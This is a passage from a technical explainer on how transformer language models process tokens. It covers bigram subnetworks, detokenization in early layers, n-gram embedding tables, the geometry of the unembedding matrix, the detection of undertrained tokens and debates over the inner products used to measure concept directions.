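The last column weakens this second argument. When the embedding and unembedding are trained, random layers do almost as well as trained ones, so the bigram information must come largely from those two matrices, and the mask only has to leave a suitable connection between them. However, none of these masks had a sparsity penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison whether random layers also contain a good subnetwork with only 0.17% of the weights.

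Choosing which of several hundred million random weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that an untrained image network contains a subnetwork that matches a smaller trained network on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021), Shen, Yao and colleagues built a translation model by selecting different subsets of the weights in a single random layer. It scored 29.45 on a German–English benchmark. With pretrained embeddings, it scored 34.14, which is 98% of a trained model's score. Training only the embeddings of an otherwise random transformer is also enough for many tasks, according to *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024).

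Finding a bigram subnetwork in the first MLP is therefore weak evidence that the MLP learned bigrams during training. The ablations and the rotation in the full models are better evidence for the first layer's role, because they show what the trained model does with its own weights.

### What the comparison says about tying

The pattern appears in both untied Pythia and tied GPT-2, so tying can't be its only cause. Pythia 160M's subnetwork is also about eight times as large as GPT-2 Small's for about the same correlation, although the mask covers equally many weights in both models. If tying were the main cause, one might expect GPT-2 to need the larger subnetwork, since it has to overcome the symmetry of its direct path. However, the ratio is approximate because Chang and Bergen tried only a few values of λ, and the two model families differ in many ways besides tying.

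Untied matrices also aren't fully independent. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, compared W_E and W_U in Pythia models from 14M to 1.4B parameters, using an index that runs from 0 for two separately initialised matrices to 1 for tied ones. The models scored between 0.23 and 0.35, so their two matrices share some structure. The comparison with GPT-2 is therefore between weak and strong coupling. It rules out exact tying as a requirement, but tying may still affect how much work the first layer has to do.

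### Neurons that respond to single tokens

In an earlier study, *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found a less concentrated pattern. They examined MLP neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, which sets negative inputs to exactly zero, so a neuron is either on or off. They searched the lower half of each model for token-detecting neurons. A neuron qualified if it responded to at least 95% of the occurrences of each token in a group of at most five, and if that group accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

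The 66B model has 5,351 such neurons, most of which respond to variants of one word. One in layer 5 responds to "weather" with or without a capital or a leading space. Its output weights raise the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", as a bigram table would, but they also lower the logits of "weather" and its variants. Over 80% of these neurons write in a direction away from the tokens that activate them, compared with about half for random directions.

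These detectors are spread across layers. In the 66B model, each layer has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover more than 10,000, and each layer adds mostly new ones. Chang and Bergen note that their results place the change to next-token representations much earlier. The two findings are compatible. A sparsity penalty discourages keeping two copies of the same information, so the mask may select the first MLP even if later layers also hold bigrams. Voita and colleagues count only neurons devoted to a few tokens, so they miss any bigram that many general-purpose neurons encode together.

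They interpret the negative writes as explicitly removing the current token from the residual stream. But OPT uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a neuron that writes against the unembedding vector of "weather" also writes against its embedding, ignoring the final LayerNorm. The same neuron can therefore erase the input token and counteract the direct path's tendency to repeat it. In an untied model, where the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, lowering the logit of "weather" would leave its embedding almost unchanged.

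In later models, the typical early neuron tends to strengthen what it detects rather than remove it. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) studied 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose neurons multiply two readings of the stream together. They computed the cosine between the weights of one reading and the output weights. A positive value means the neuron tends to strengthen what it detects, and a negative value means it tends to remove it. In all 12 models, the median is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

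A few thousand token detectors could easily have little effect on a median, so this doesn't refute Voita and colleagues. A more direct test would be to find the detectors in an untied model and compare each one's output weights with the embedding and unembedding vectors of the token that activates it. If the weights point away from the embedding, the detector removes the input, and if they point away only from the unembedding vector, it just prevents the model from repeating the token.

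## How early layers join several tokens into one word

An effective embedding describes a single token, but tokenizers split many words and names into several. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, and "astern" is an unrelated nautical word. The four columns of W_E can't contain the meaning of the whole word, so the layers have to build it, a process researchers call detokenization.

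The last token is the natural place for the combined word. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the position of "astern" has access to all four tokens.

### Which tokens GPT-2's first layer attends to

To join the pieces, some attention head has to find the earlier ones. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues look for such heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, using only its weights. With the biases included, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is

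(W_Q x_i + b_Q) · (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + cᵀ x_j + terms without j, where c = W_Kᵀ b_Q

The softmax cancels the terms without j, so the key bias b_K has no effect at all. In the first layer, after folding, x_i = (e_i + p_i) / s_i, where e_i is the token's embedding, p_i the position vector and s_i LayerNorm's scale. The score becomes

(e_i + p_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + p_j) / (s_i s_j) + cᵀ (e_j + p_j) / s_j

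Multiplying this out gives six terms:

| Term, before dividing by the scales | Depends on | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| e_iᵀ W_QK e_j | both tokens | in some heads, tokens that form a word or name with the current one |
| p_iᵀ W_QK p_j | both positions | nearby tokens, with a wave-like pattern further back |
| cᵀ p_j | earlier position | later positions, almost in a straight line |
| cᵀ e_j | earlier token | rare tokens, in several heads |
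| e_iᵀ W_QK p_j and p_iᵀ W_QK e_j | one token and one position | little effect on attention |

The two position-only terms together concentrate attention on the nearest tokens. The token–token term determines which of those tokens belongs with the current one. For the current token "iens", Kamoda and colleagues ranked all 50,257 possible earlier tokens by this term. In head 0.7, " sap" comes first and "Al" second, which gives "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

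To test this beyond single examples, Kamoda and colleagues compared each head's ranking with bigram counts from OpenWebText. Their measure, the AUROC, is 1 if the tokens that precede the current one in the corpus all rank at the top, and 0.5 for a random ranking. Averaged over all current tokens, head 0.7 scored 0.88 and head 0.11 scored 0.81. Head 0.1, which attends to copies of the current token, scored 0.40. They also ran the model on real text and found that head 0.7 attends mostly to the nearest tokens, as expected from the position terms.

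Bigram counts also include pairs such as "of the", which are not pieces of one word. A high AUROC therefore shows that a head attends to frequent neighbours, which it may do for reasons other than detokenization. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how the model avoids joining words that are already complete. Their analysis also covers only where the heads attend, not what they output or how MLP0 uses it.

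### Finding the whole word on its last token

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of whole words, mainly in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They first tested whether the last token's vector distinguishes real words from nonwords made by shuffling the tokens of real ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. It reached only 61% on the second-to-last token of longer words, so the signal depends on having the complete word.

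They then artificially split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which column of W_E was closest to the vector at the last piece. This is a logit lens with W_E in place of W_U, because the aim is to find which word the model represents at that position, not which token it predicts next. At layer 15, the closest column was that of the original word in over 80% of cases. With typos instead of clean splits, the figure was about 40%.

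Words that always take several tokens have no column to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden vector into another prompt in place of a token's embedding. The prompt was an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may not join the tokens of those words, or it may represent the words in a form that the prompt can't reveal.

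Attention weights suggest how the model joins the pieces of a word. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the first token in the first two or three layers, and much more weakly after that. Single-token words attend less to the preceding token at first, and more later.

The MLPs seem to supply much of the word itself. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP outputs at the second piece that the lens decodes as the whole word. Removing these outputs, which occur in about 5% of layers, cut the share of words that could be decoded from the residual stream with the lens from 85% to 18%. Removing random MLP outputs had little effect. This test is partly circular, because the lens is used both to choose which outputs to remove and to measure the effect. A second test avoids this problem by splitting a country's name and asking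 the model for the country's capital. Removing the matching outputs cut accuracy from 88% to 41%, while removing random ones cut it to 74%.

The joined vectors can become new vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues fitted two linear maps from the hidden vectors, one to the embeddings and one to the unembeddings, and used them to give each multi-token word a column in W_E and a row in W_U. After they briefly trained only the new entries, the model's next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 51.9%, close to the original 52.2%. Accuracy was 47.3% when the entries started from the average of the pieces' vectors, so the early layers compute something more useful than that average.

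### How the separate tokens fade

To study what happens to the individual tokens of a word, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes for each layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to recover the current token, the next one or one of the three before it. Each probe maps d numbers to V scores, so it has the same shape as W_U. They tested the probes on 80,606 last tokens of multi-token words from Wikipedia, and on the last tokens of names such as "Star Wars".

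At these positions, the probes quickly lose accuracy in the early layers, for both the previous tokens and the current one. This drop doesn't occur at other positions, including the first token of a name. Feucht and colleagues call the effect erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model is combining several tokens into one unit.

In the Patchscopes results, the model can often write out all the pieces of a word from a single vector, so their identities must still be recoverable, and "erasure" is probably too strong a word. A linear probe may miss them because the vector now encodes the word, and later layers can work out the spelling from that.

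The effect is also too noisy to identify individual words. Feucht and colleagues built a score from the drop in probe accuracy between layers 1 and 9 and used it to extract units from 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama-2-7B, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 units were multi-token words or names, but they included fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the units were multi-token words or names. Its vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words are split into several tokens, and many of its units were longer phrases.

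### One split word through the layers

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) provide causal evidence for this process in Llama-2-7B. They split single-token words in two and measure how well the model rejoins them by the cosine similarity, at layer 30, between the last piece's vector and the unsplit word's vector. The model successfully joins " po" and "or" (cosine 0.91 to "poor") but fails to join " err" and "or" (0.48 to "error"). This measure tracks behaviour. In the fifth of words with the highest cosine, the split and unsplit versions have the same top next-token prediction 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

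The two words share their last token, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copy the output of one component from the "poor" run into the "error" run and check whether the result moves towards "poor". Combined with their averages over thousands of pairs, this gives the following sequence for "poor":

1. In layer 0, the model processes "or" much as it would in any other word. Copying layer 0's outputs between the runs changes nothing, but removing its MLP output does about as much damage as removing layer 1's.
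2. In layer 1, a few heads at "or" read from " po". Three of them carry most of the effect. What they write has a cosine of only about 0.05 with the embedding of the whole word, yet copying the layer's full attention output closes 53% of the gap between failure and success.
3. The MLP of layer 1 combines this small write with what is already at "or".
4. After layer 2, the vector at "or" contains enough to close 80% of the gap.

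For the third step, Busigin and Pinter use pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" with "lder" and "fo" with "od". The attention outputs in these pairs are nearly identical, and copying them closes 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of layer 1 closes 53%. Attention in layer 1 also moves information between ordinary words, but copying its output in pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" has only about an eighth of the effect.

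Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about whether the MLP looks up a stored word. They multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4 and found that the cosine changed smoothly, which they take as evidence against a discrete lookup. But scaling the output is a weak test of how the MLP produced it, because even a vector retrieved from a perfect lookup table would have a gradual effect if scaled this way. Varying the MLP's input gradually would be a better test. Kaplan and colleagues also describe their lexicon as a soft one that combines several vectors, so the two accounts may not differ much.

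The layer at which a word counts as joined depends on the test. Copying vectors puts it at layer 2 for two-piece words, Patchscopes works best at layers 5 to 7, and the closest match to W_E comes around layer 15. The tests use different sets of words, but the order makes sense because later layers can use a word's representation well before it resembles an input embedding.

### Longer words and newer models

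Longer words take more layers to join. In Llama-2-7B, a six-piece word reaches the 80% mark by layer 6. The middle pieces pass information along, and corrupting all of them in a five-piece word lowers the final cosine by up to 21%.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour between attention and MLPs in twelve models from eight families. Models with rotary position embeddings need 1 to 5 layers to reach 80%, while those with learned position vectors, as in GPT-2, need 5 to 10. Busigin and Pinter suggest that learned position vectors make it harder for a head to find the preceding token, but they haven't tested this. GPT-2 Small is narrower than any of the twelve models, but if it follows the same pattern, the first-layer heads that Kamoda and colleagues found only begin to join the tokens.

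All of this evidence comes from words that have their own token. Rare names need detokenization most, but they have no unsplit version for comparison. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used Patchscopes on naturally split words in 14 languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The vector at "ay" already decodes as "Lay" in the first layer, and the vector at "la" decodes as "Layla" in the fifth. They saw this gradual merging from the front in many languages, including Gujarati. Their criterion counts a success at any layer, which gives deeper models more chances, so it is a poor basis for comparing model sizes.

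### Where the single-token description ends

An effective embedding assigns "or" the same vector in "poor" and "error". In Llama-2-7B, it describes a word's last piece reasonably well after layer 0, but not after layer 1. In GPT-2 Small, it may fail earlier because, in running text, MLP0's input already includes information that the first-layer heads have moved from the preceding piece. In Pythia, MLP0's input depends only on the current token, so the MLPs can't start joining pieces before layer 1.

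Even a word that has its own token may not keep its own representation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an earlier Patchscopes example with the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the vector decodes as a country in layers 1 to 3, as a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and as Diana in layer 6. To analyse a later head that attends to a split word or a name, one should therefore run the whole phrase through the early layers and use the vector at its last token.

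### Input embeddings for several tokens

If early layers keep rebuilding the same combinations, a model could store vectors for them instead. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, as *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) calls its design, adds up embeddings for the current token, the last two tokens, and so on up to n. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) uses an average:

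e_i = (1/N) (E_0(t_i) + Σ_n E_n(H_n(t_{i−n+1}, …, t_i))), with n from 2 to N

E_0 is the ordinary embedding table. H_n is a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any n tokens into a row number of the table E_n. These tables have far fewer rows than there are possible n-grams, so unrelated n-grams sometimes share a row. With N = 3, the input at "la" in "Layla" includes a single vector for all three pieces together before any layer has run.

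This also extends the direct path. Multiplying E_2's vectors by W_U gives logits that depend on the last two tokens, so even a model without layers could learn which token tends to follow a given pair. The unembedding doesn't have to grow, even if the single-token table is tied, because the n-gram vectors don't have to also serve as unembedding vectors. In *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025), a separate transformer produces the vectors for frequent n-grams, and the model uses them only as inputs.

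Cheng and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Peking University, add the n-gram vectors inside the network. Their module, Engram, multiplies each retrieved vector by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from how well the vector matches the current residual stream. They compared two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and the same computation per token. One used 5.7 billion of its parameters for Engram. The Engram model scored 60.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 57.4% for the other. At the last tokens of names, layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled layer 12 of the other model, which would be expected if the lookup lets the model skip several layers of joining tokens.

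In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single Engram module worked best just before the second layer's attention, which is where Llama-2-7B joins its two-piece words. Cheng and colleagues explain that one round of attention gives the gate some context, but if the module is placed later, the early layers have to do the joining.

By October 2026, released models included such tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has them in blocks 2 and 15, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has one in block 2. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", DeepSeek's gate is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". Setting the tables to zero lowers the model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known entities, from 52.4% to about 16%. The answers remain fluent but contain wrong facts, so the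 tables evidently store knowledge about names as well as helping to join their pieces. The drop overstates how much a transformer needs such tables, because this model trained with them from the start and its early layers were under less pressure to learn the same work.

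## The geometry of the unembedding

The earlier layers affect the prediction only through the dot products of the final vector with the V rows of W_U. Those rows are fixed after training, so their lengths and the angles between them determine which tokens a head or neuron can promote, and which it can only promote together.

### What a write does to the logits

Suppose a component adds the vector v to the final residual stream. With LayerNorm folded into W_U and its scale held constant, the logits change by W_U v, so the logit of token i changes by w_i · v, where w_i is its unembedding vector. Only differences between tokens affect the prediction, so it helps to subtract the average change:

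centred change for token i = (w_i − ū) · v, where ū is the mean of all V unembedding vectors

A vocabulary of three tokens in two dimensions is enough to show the effect. Let the write be v = (1, 0):

| Token | Unembedding vector | Change in logit | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | (2, 0) | +2 | +1.33 |
| "London" | (1, 1) | +1 | +0.33 |
| "the" | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1.67 |

Centring subtracts 0.67 from every change. It keeps the order of the tokens and all the differences between them, so a list of the most promoted tokens stays the same. Cosines do change. The vector of "Paris" has a cosine of 1 with this write before centring and 0.89 afterwards, while the cosine for "the" goes from −0.71 to −0.98. A claim that a write "aligns" with a token therefore needs to specify whether W_U was centred. (This centring averages over tokens. The centring inside LayerNorm averages over the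 d entries of a single vector.)

A positive centred change doesn't guarantee a higher probability. If the three tokens start with equal logits, the write lowers the probability of "London" from 0.33 to 0.26, because "Paris" gains so much more. For a very small write, the change is

change in p_i ≈ p_i (w_i · v − Σ_k p_k w_k · v)

The average in the bracket weights each token by its current probability, while centring weights all tokens equally. Equal weighting suits analysis of the model's parameters because it doesn't depend on the context, but whether a token gains probability depends on the probability-weighted average.

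### Why tokens rise together

To raise the probability of "Paris" without changing the odds between the other two tokens, a write has to change their logits by the same amount. The write (0, −1) does this by lowering both by 1 and leaving the "Paris" logit unchanged. Such a write exists for any three tokens whose unembedding vectors, plotted as points, don't lie on a line, because a write has two coordinates and only two logit differences to set. In GPT-2 Small, a write has 768 coordinates and there are 50,256 differences, so in general no write raises one token's probability while changing all the other logits equally.

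If we add a fourth token, "Lyon", at (1.8, 0.2), the same write changes its logit by −0.2. "Lyon" therefore rises by 0.8 relative to "London" and "the", almost as much as "Paris". The shortest write that raises "Paris" by one logit more than "Lyon" is (2.5, −2.5), which raises "Paris" by 5 and "Lyon" by 4, and lowers "the" by 5. In general, a write of length |v| can't change the difference between the logits of tokens i and k by more than |v| × |w_i − w_k|, so the logits of tokens with nearby vectors rise and fall together. Such tokens typically fit the same contexts, since by Bertolotti and Cazzola's argument, tokens with equal probabilities in every context have the same unembedding vector.

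One can also ask which write comes closest to raising a token alone. Let S be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token counted once:

S = (1/V) Σ_i (w_i − ū)(w_i − ū)ᵀ

The mean squared centred change over the vocabulary is vᵀ S v. The write that minimises it for a fixed change to token i points in the direction S⁻¹(w_i − ū). For "Paris" in the three-token example, this is (0, −3), the same direction as the write found above.

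The same calculation gives the size of the side effects. Let q_i = (w_i − ū)ᵀ S⁻¹ (w_i − ū). If the best write raises token i by 1, the squared changes over the whole vocabulary add up to V / q_i, and q_i averages d. For a token with average q_i in GPT-2 Small, the sum is about 65, so the other tokens change by only about 0.036 each (root mean square). These side effects are unavoidable, and they are larger for tokens whose vectors are close to w_i. The disadvantage of this write is that it is long, because S⁻¹ favours directions in which the unembedding vectors vary little, and a component has to write a long vector in those directions to have much effect.

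### Lengths, mean direction and spectrum

The rows of W_U differ in length, and a vector written to the residual stream at a given angle to a token's row changes that token's logit more if the row is longer. In the models that McDougall et al. and Lopardo et al. examined, common function words have shorter rows than moderately common words. Sorting tokens by logit change therefore favours those with long rows, unlike sorting by cosine similarity.

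In an untied model, plain gradient descent would never move the mean vector ū from its random initial value. At each position, the loss gradient for row k is (p_k − y_k) x. Both the probabilities p_k and the targets y_k sum to 1, so the gradients of all rows sum to zero. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's update separately, so its updates need not cancel and the mean can drift. In a tied model, gradients from the input side can also move the mean. The shared offset that Arora found in GPT-Neo is an extreme case of a large mean.

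A large mean also distorts the singular values. Without centring, the direction of ū can have one of the largest singular values of W_U, although a write along it may change nearly all logits equally and so barely affect the prediction. After centring, a write of length 1 along a singular direction with singular value σ changes the logits by a root mean square of σ / √V. In the three-token example, this change is 1.30 for the strongest direction and 0.30 for the weakest.

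Elhage and colleagues measured this spread with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, and inferred that most of the residual stream is free for layers to pass information to each other. They regarded the directions that only one set uses as a kind of upper bound on how much the two sets share a subspace.

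They describe these results without giving figures, and "free" may be too strong. Where W_U has low variance, a write has little effect on the logits per unit of length, but a longer write can make up for this. Some late neurons change the model's confidence by writing mainly into the weakest directions. W_U has rank at most d, even if its spectrum is perfectly flat.

### Finding tokens the model hardly saw

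The output gradient also changes the unembedding rows of tokens that never occur in the training text. For such a token, y_k is always 0, so every update pushes its row away from the current final vector x by an amount proportional to p_k. The rows of all unseen tokens receive similar updates and end up pointing in a similar direction. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses this to find undertrained tokens, which can exist because developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. The title refers to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token known for producing strange output.

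The method starts from a few tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders. It averages their rows of W_U and ranks every other token by its cosine with this average. In untied models, the length of a token's column in W_E is a simpler indicator. If the token never occurs in the input, only weight decay changes that column, so it shrinks towards zero or, without weight decay, keeps its usually small initial length. The two indicators can disagree about control tokens such as a start marker, which appear in the input but are never prediction targets, so only their embeddings are trained.

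Land and Bartolo then test the 2% of tokens ranked most suspicious. They use repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely, and count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

| Model | Tied | Vocabulary | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | yes | 50,257 | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | no | 50,400 | 200 | 999 |
| Pythia 6.7B | no | 50,277 | 14 | 993 |
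| Llama 3 8B | no | 128,256 | 556 | 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | no | 151,646 | 2,450 | 2,966 |
| Gemma 2B | yes | 256,000 | 3,161 | 5,117 |
| Gemma 7B | yes | 256,000 | 800 | 5,117 |

GPT-J has more undertrained tokens than GPT-2, probably because it uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is undertrained in GPT-J but is not among GPT-2's confirmed undertrained tokens. Pythia, whose tokenizer was built from the same dataset the model was trained on, has very few. OLMo uses Pythia's tokenizer with different training data and has more than ten times as many. Many undertrained tokens are fragments left over from building the vocabulary, such as " TheNitrome", which the tokenizer uses only as a step towards " TheNitromeFan".

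OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could check the indicators directly against how often each token occurs in training. All the indicators correlate strongly with this frequency, from rare to very common tokens. When Land and Bartolo tested nearly the entire vocabulary, 191 tokens met the criterion, and 175 of them were in the most suspicious 2%. This 2% cut-off works less well for a model with many undertrained tokens. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested tokens were confirmed as undertrained, so there are probably more below the cut-off.

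These tokens also complicate the interpretation of writes to the residual stream. Because their unembedding rows share a direction, a write with a component along it raises all their logits at once. They can then fill the top of the list of tokens the write promotes most, even if the write has nothing to do with their text. It is safer to remove them before ranking.

### Whether angles between unembedding vectors mean anything

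It is tempting to treat the cosine between two unembedding vectors as a measure of how similar the tokens are. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, object that training doesn't determine these cosines. Take any invertible d-by-d matrix A and any vector b, and replace

w_i with A w_i + b, and x with (Aᵀ)⁻¹ x

The matrices cancel in every dot product, and b adds the same amount to all logits, so the probabilities don't change, but the angles between token vectors and their lengths can. If A multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the cosine between "Paris" at (2, 0) and "London" at (1, 1) falls from 0.71 to 0.10, although the model makes the same predictions. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both versions.

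Some properties survive any such change. The logit change w_i · v stays the same, up to a constant shared by all tokens, because writes transform in the same way as x. If the difference between "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man", it stays parallel. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

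Park and colleagues choose an inner product by a principle about concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary each without the other, as with gender and language in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Such concepts should have perpendicular directions. They also assume that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept gives little information about its value on the other. A simple inner product that fits both requirements is

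⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀ S⁻¹ u′

where u and u′ are differences between unembedding vectors and S is the covariance matrix defined above. Using it is equivalent to whitening, which means changing coordinates so that the unembedding vectors have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. The principle leaves d numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them.

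The replacement above turns S into A S Aᵀ but leaves uᵀ S⁻¹ u′ unchanged, which is a practical advantage of this inner product that doesn't depend on concepts. Multiplying by S⁻¹ also turns a direction for measuring a concept into one for changing it. If u is the average difference between female and male words, u · x measures which of the two the model expects, and the write S⁻¹u shifts the prediction towards the female words. By the least-squares argument, this write comes closest to raising the female words and lowering the male ones while leaving the rest of the vocabulary unchanged.

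Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, each defined by between 4 and 63 pairs of words. For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the words in a pair aligned with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as different verb endings, were not. Adding the write for gender after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

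### Objections to whitening

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular. They mainly address a sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park and colleagues extend the method to categories such as animals and mammals. Using the sequel's code, Golechha and colleagues replaced the animals with five categories of about a hundred random words each, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The random categories produced the same perpendicular pattern, as did a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

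The three-token example shows why. After whitening, "Paris", "London" and "the" form an equilateral triangle, as would any three tokens that don't lie on a line, so no information about their original positions is left. With far more tokens than dimensions, whitening can't make them all equally far apart, but random directions in high dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. In LLaMA-2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

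This makes perpendicular directions weak evidence that a model has learned separate concepts. It matters less for the parallel word pairs, which Park and colleagues compared with random pairs under the same inner product, and for the steering results. Golechha and colleagues also consider it a fault that words for joy and sadness are perpendicular rather than opposed. This objection is less convincing, because unembedding vectors reflect when a token is likely to come next, and "joy" and "sadness" fit many of the same sentences.

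The method covers only concepts that can be expressed as a difference between single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so the word has no unembedding vector of its own. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept may take a phrase or a paragraph to express, and Golechha and colleagues give truthfulness and sycophancy as examples that don't fit.

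The ordinary dot product may also be less arbitrary than Park and colleagues suggest, because a transformer can't use every matrix A. In LLaMA-2 the final vector comes out of RMSNorm, so once the gains are folded into W_U, all final vectors have the same length. A can't stretch one direction, because that would make the lengths unequal. If the final vectors point in enough different directions, A can only be a rotation or a reflection, which preserves every cosine. Adding b to every row still changes the cosines, but subtracting the mean vector ū removes b. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose that a claim about a model should hold under every change of parameters that leaves the model's function the same. Cosines between unembedding vectors seem to meet this standard if W_U is both folded and centred. Centring is needed because of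 b, and folding because scale can move from the gains to W_U without changing any output. Meeting the standard makes the cosines well defined but doesn't show that they track meaning.

The covariance S raises a different problem, since it gives a rare fragment the same weight as "the". Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, replace it with a covariance S_p that weights each token by its current probability. For a small change δ to the final vector,

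KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one ≈ ½ δᵀ S_p δ

so S_p measures how much a change matters to the prediction at hand. It equals S only if all tokens are equally likely, which a trained model almost never predicts. The appropriate geometry therefore changes from one context to the next, and no single inner product fits them all.

For steering, they move the final vector in small steps along S_p⁻¹β, where β is a direction that measures the concept, and recompute S_p at each step. In Gemma-3-4B, they steered the prediction after "build and", in a sentence about the cost of something, towards third-person verbs. Adding β directly moved probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while the new method moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". They also point out that earlier tests checked only differences between logits, so they could miss a write that leaves the difference between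 "king" and "King" unchanged while both lose probability to a third token.

The new method runs into difficulty when the model is nearly certain, because only a few tokens then contribute to S_p and it has no usable inverse. For example, if the only likely tokens are "father" and "uncle", S_p contains no direction from male to female. Park, Nief and colleagues then add a small multiple of the identity matrix to S_p, which brings back the ordinary dot product in exactly the directions S_p lacks.

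### Reading weights through the unembedding

W_U can also translate a model's weights into tokens. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues did this for MLPs in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). They treat an MLP's output as a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, and interpret each vector by the tokens it promotes most. In the notation used here, these are the tokens with the largest entries in W_U w_out. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to attention weights, turning them into token-by-token tables much like W_U W_OV W_E.

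Lists of the tokens whose unembedding vectors best match a neuron's output vector w_out are easy to overinterpret. If the unembedding vectors in GPT-2 Small pointed in independent random directions, the best match for a random vector would still have a cosine of about 0.15, because there are 50,257 candidates. Real unembedding vectors also form clusters, so a random vector near one cluster would produce a list of related words that looks like a concept. Lists from random vectors with the same length as w_out are a useful control. Even a meaningful list covers only a few tokens at one end of the ranking, and the neuron's main effect may be to lower the logits of other tokens.

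For writes in early layers, the list covers only part of the effect, the direct effect on the logits. Later layers also read the write through their own matrices, and may use directions that W_U hardly responds to. For example, Busigin and Pinter found that heads in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B help to join " po" and "or" with a write that barely resembles the embedding of "poor".

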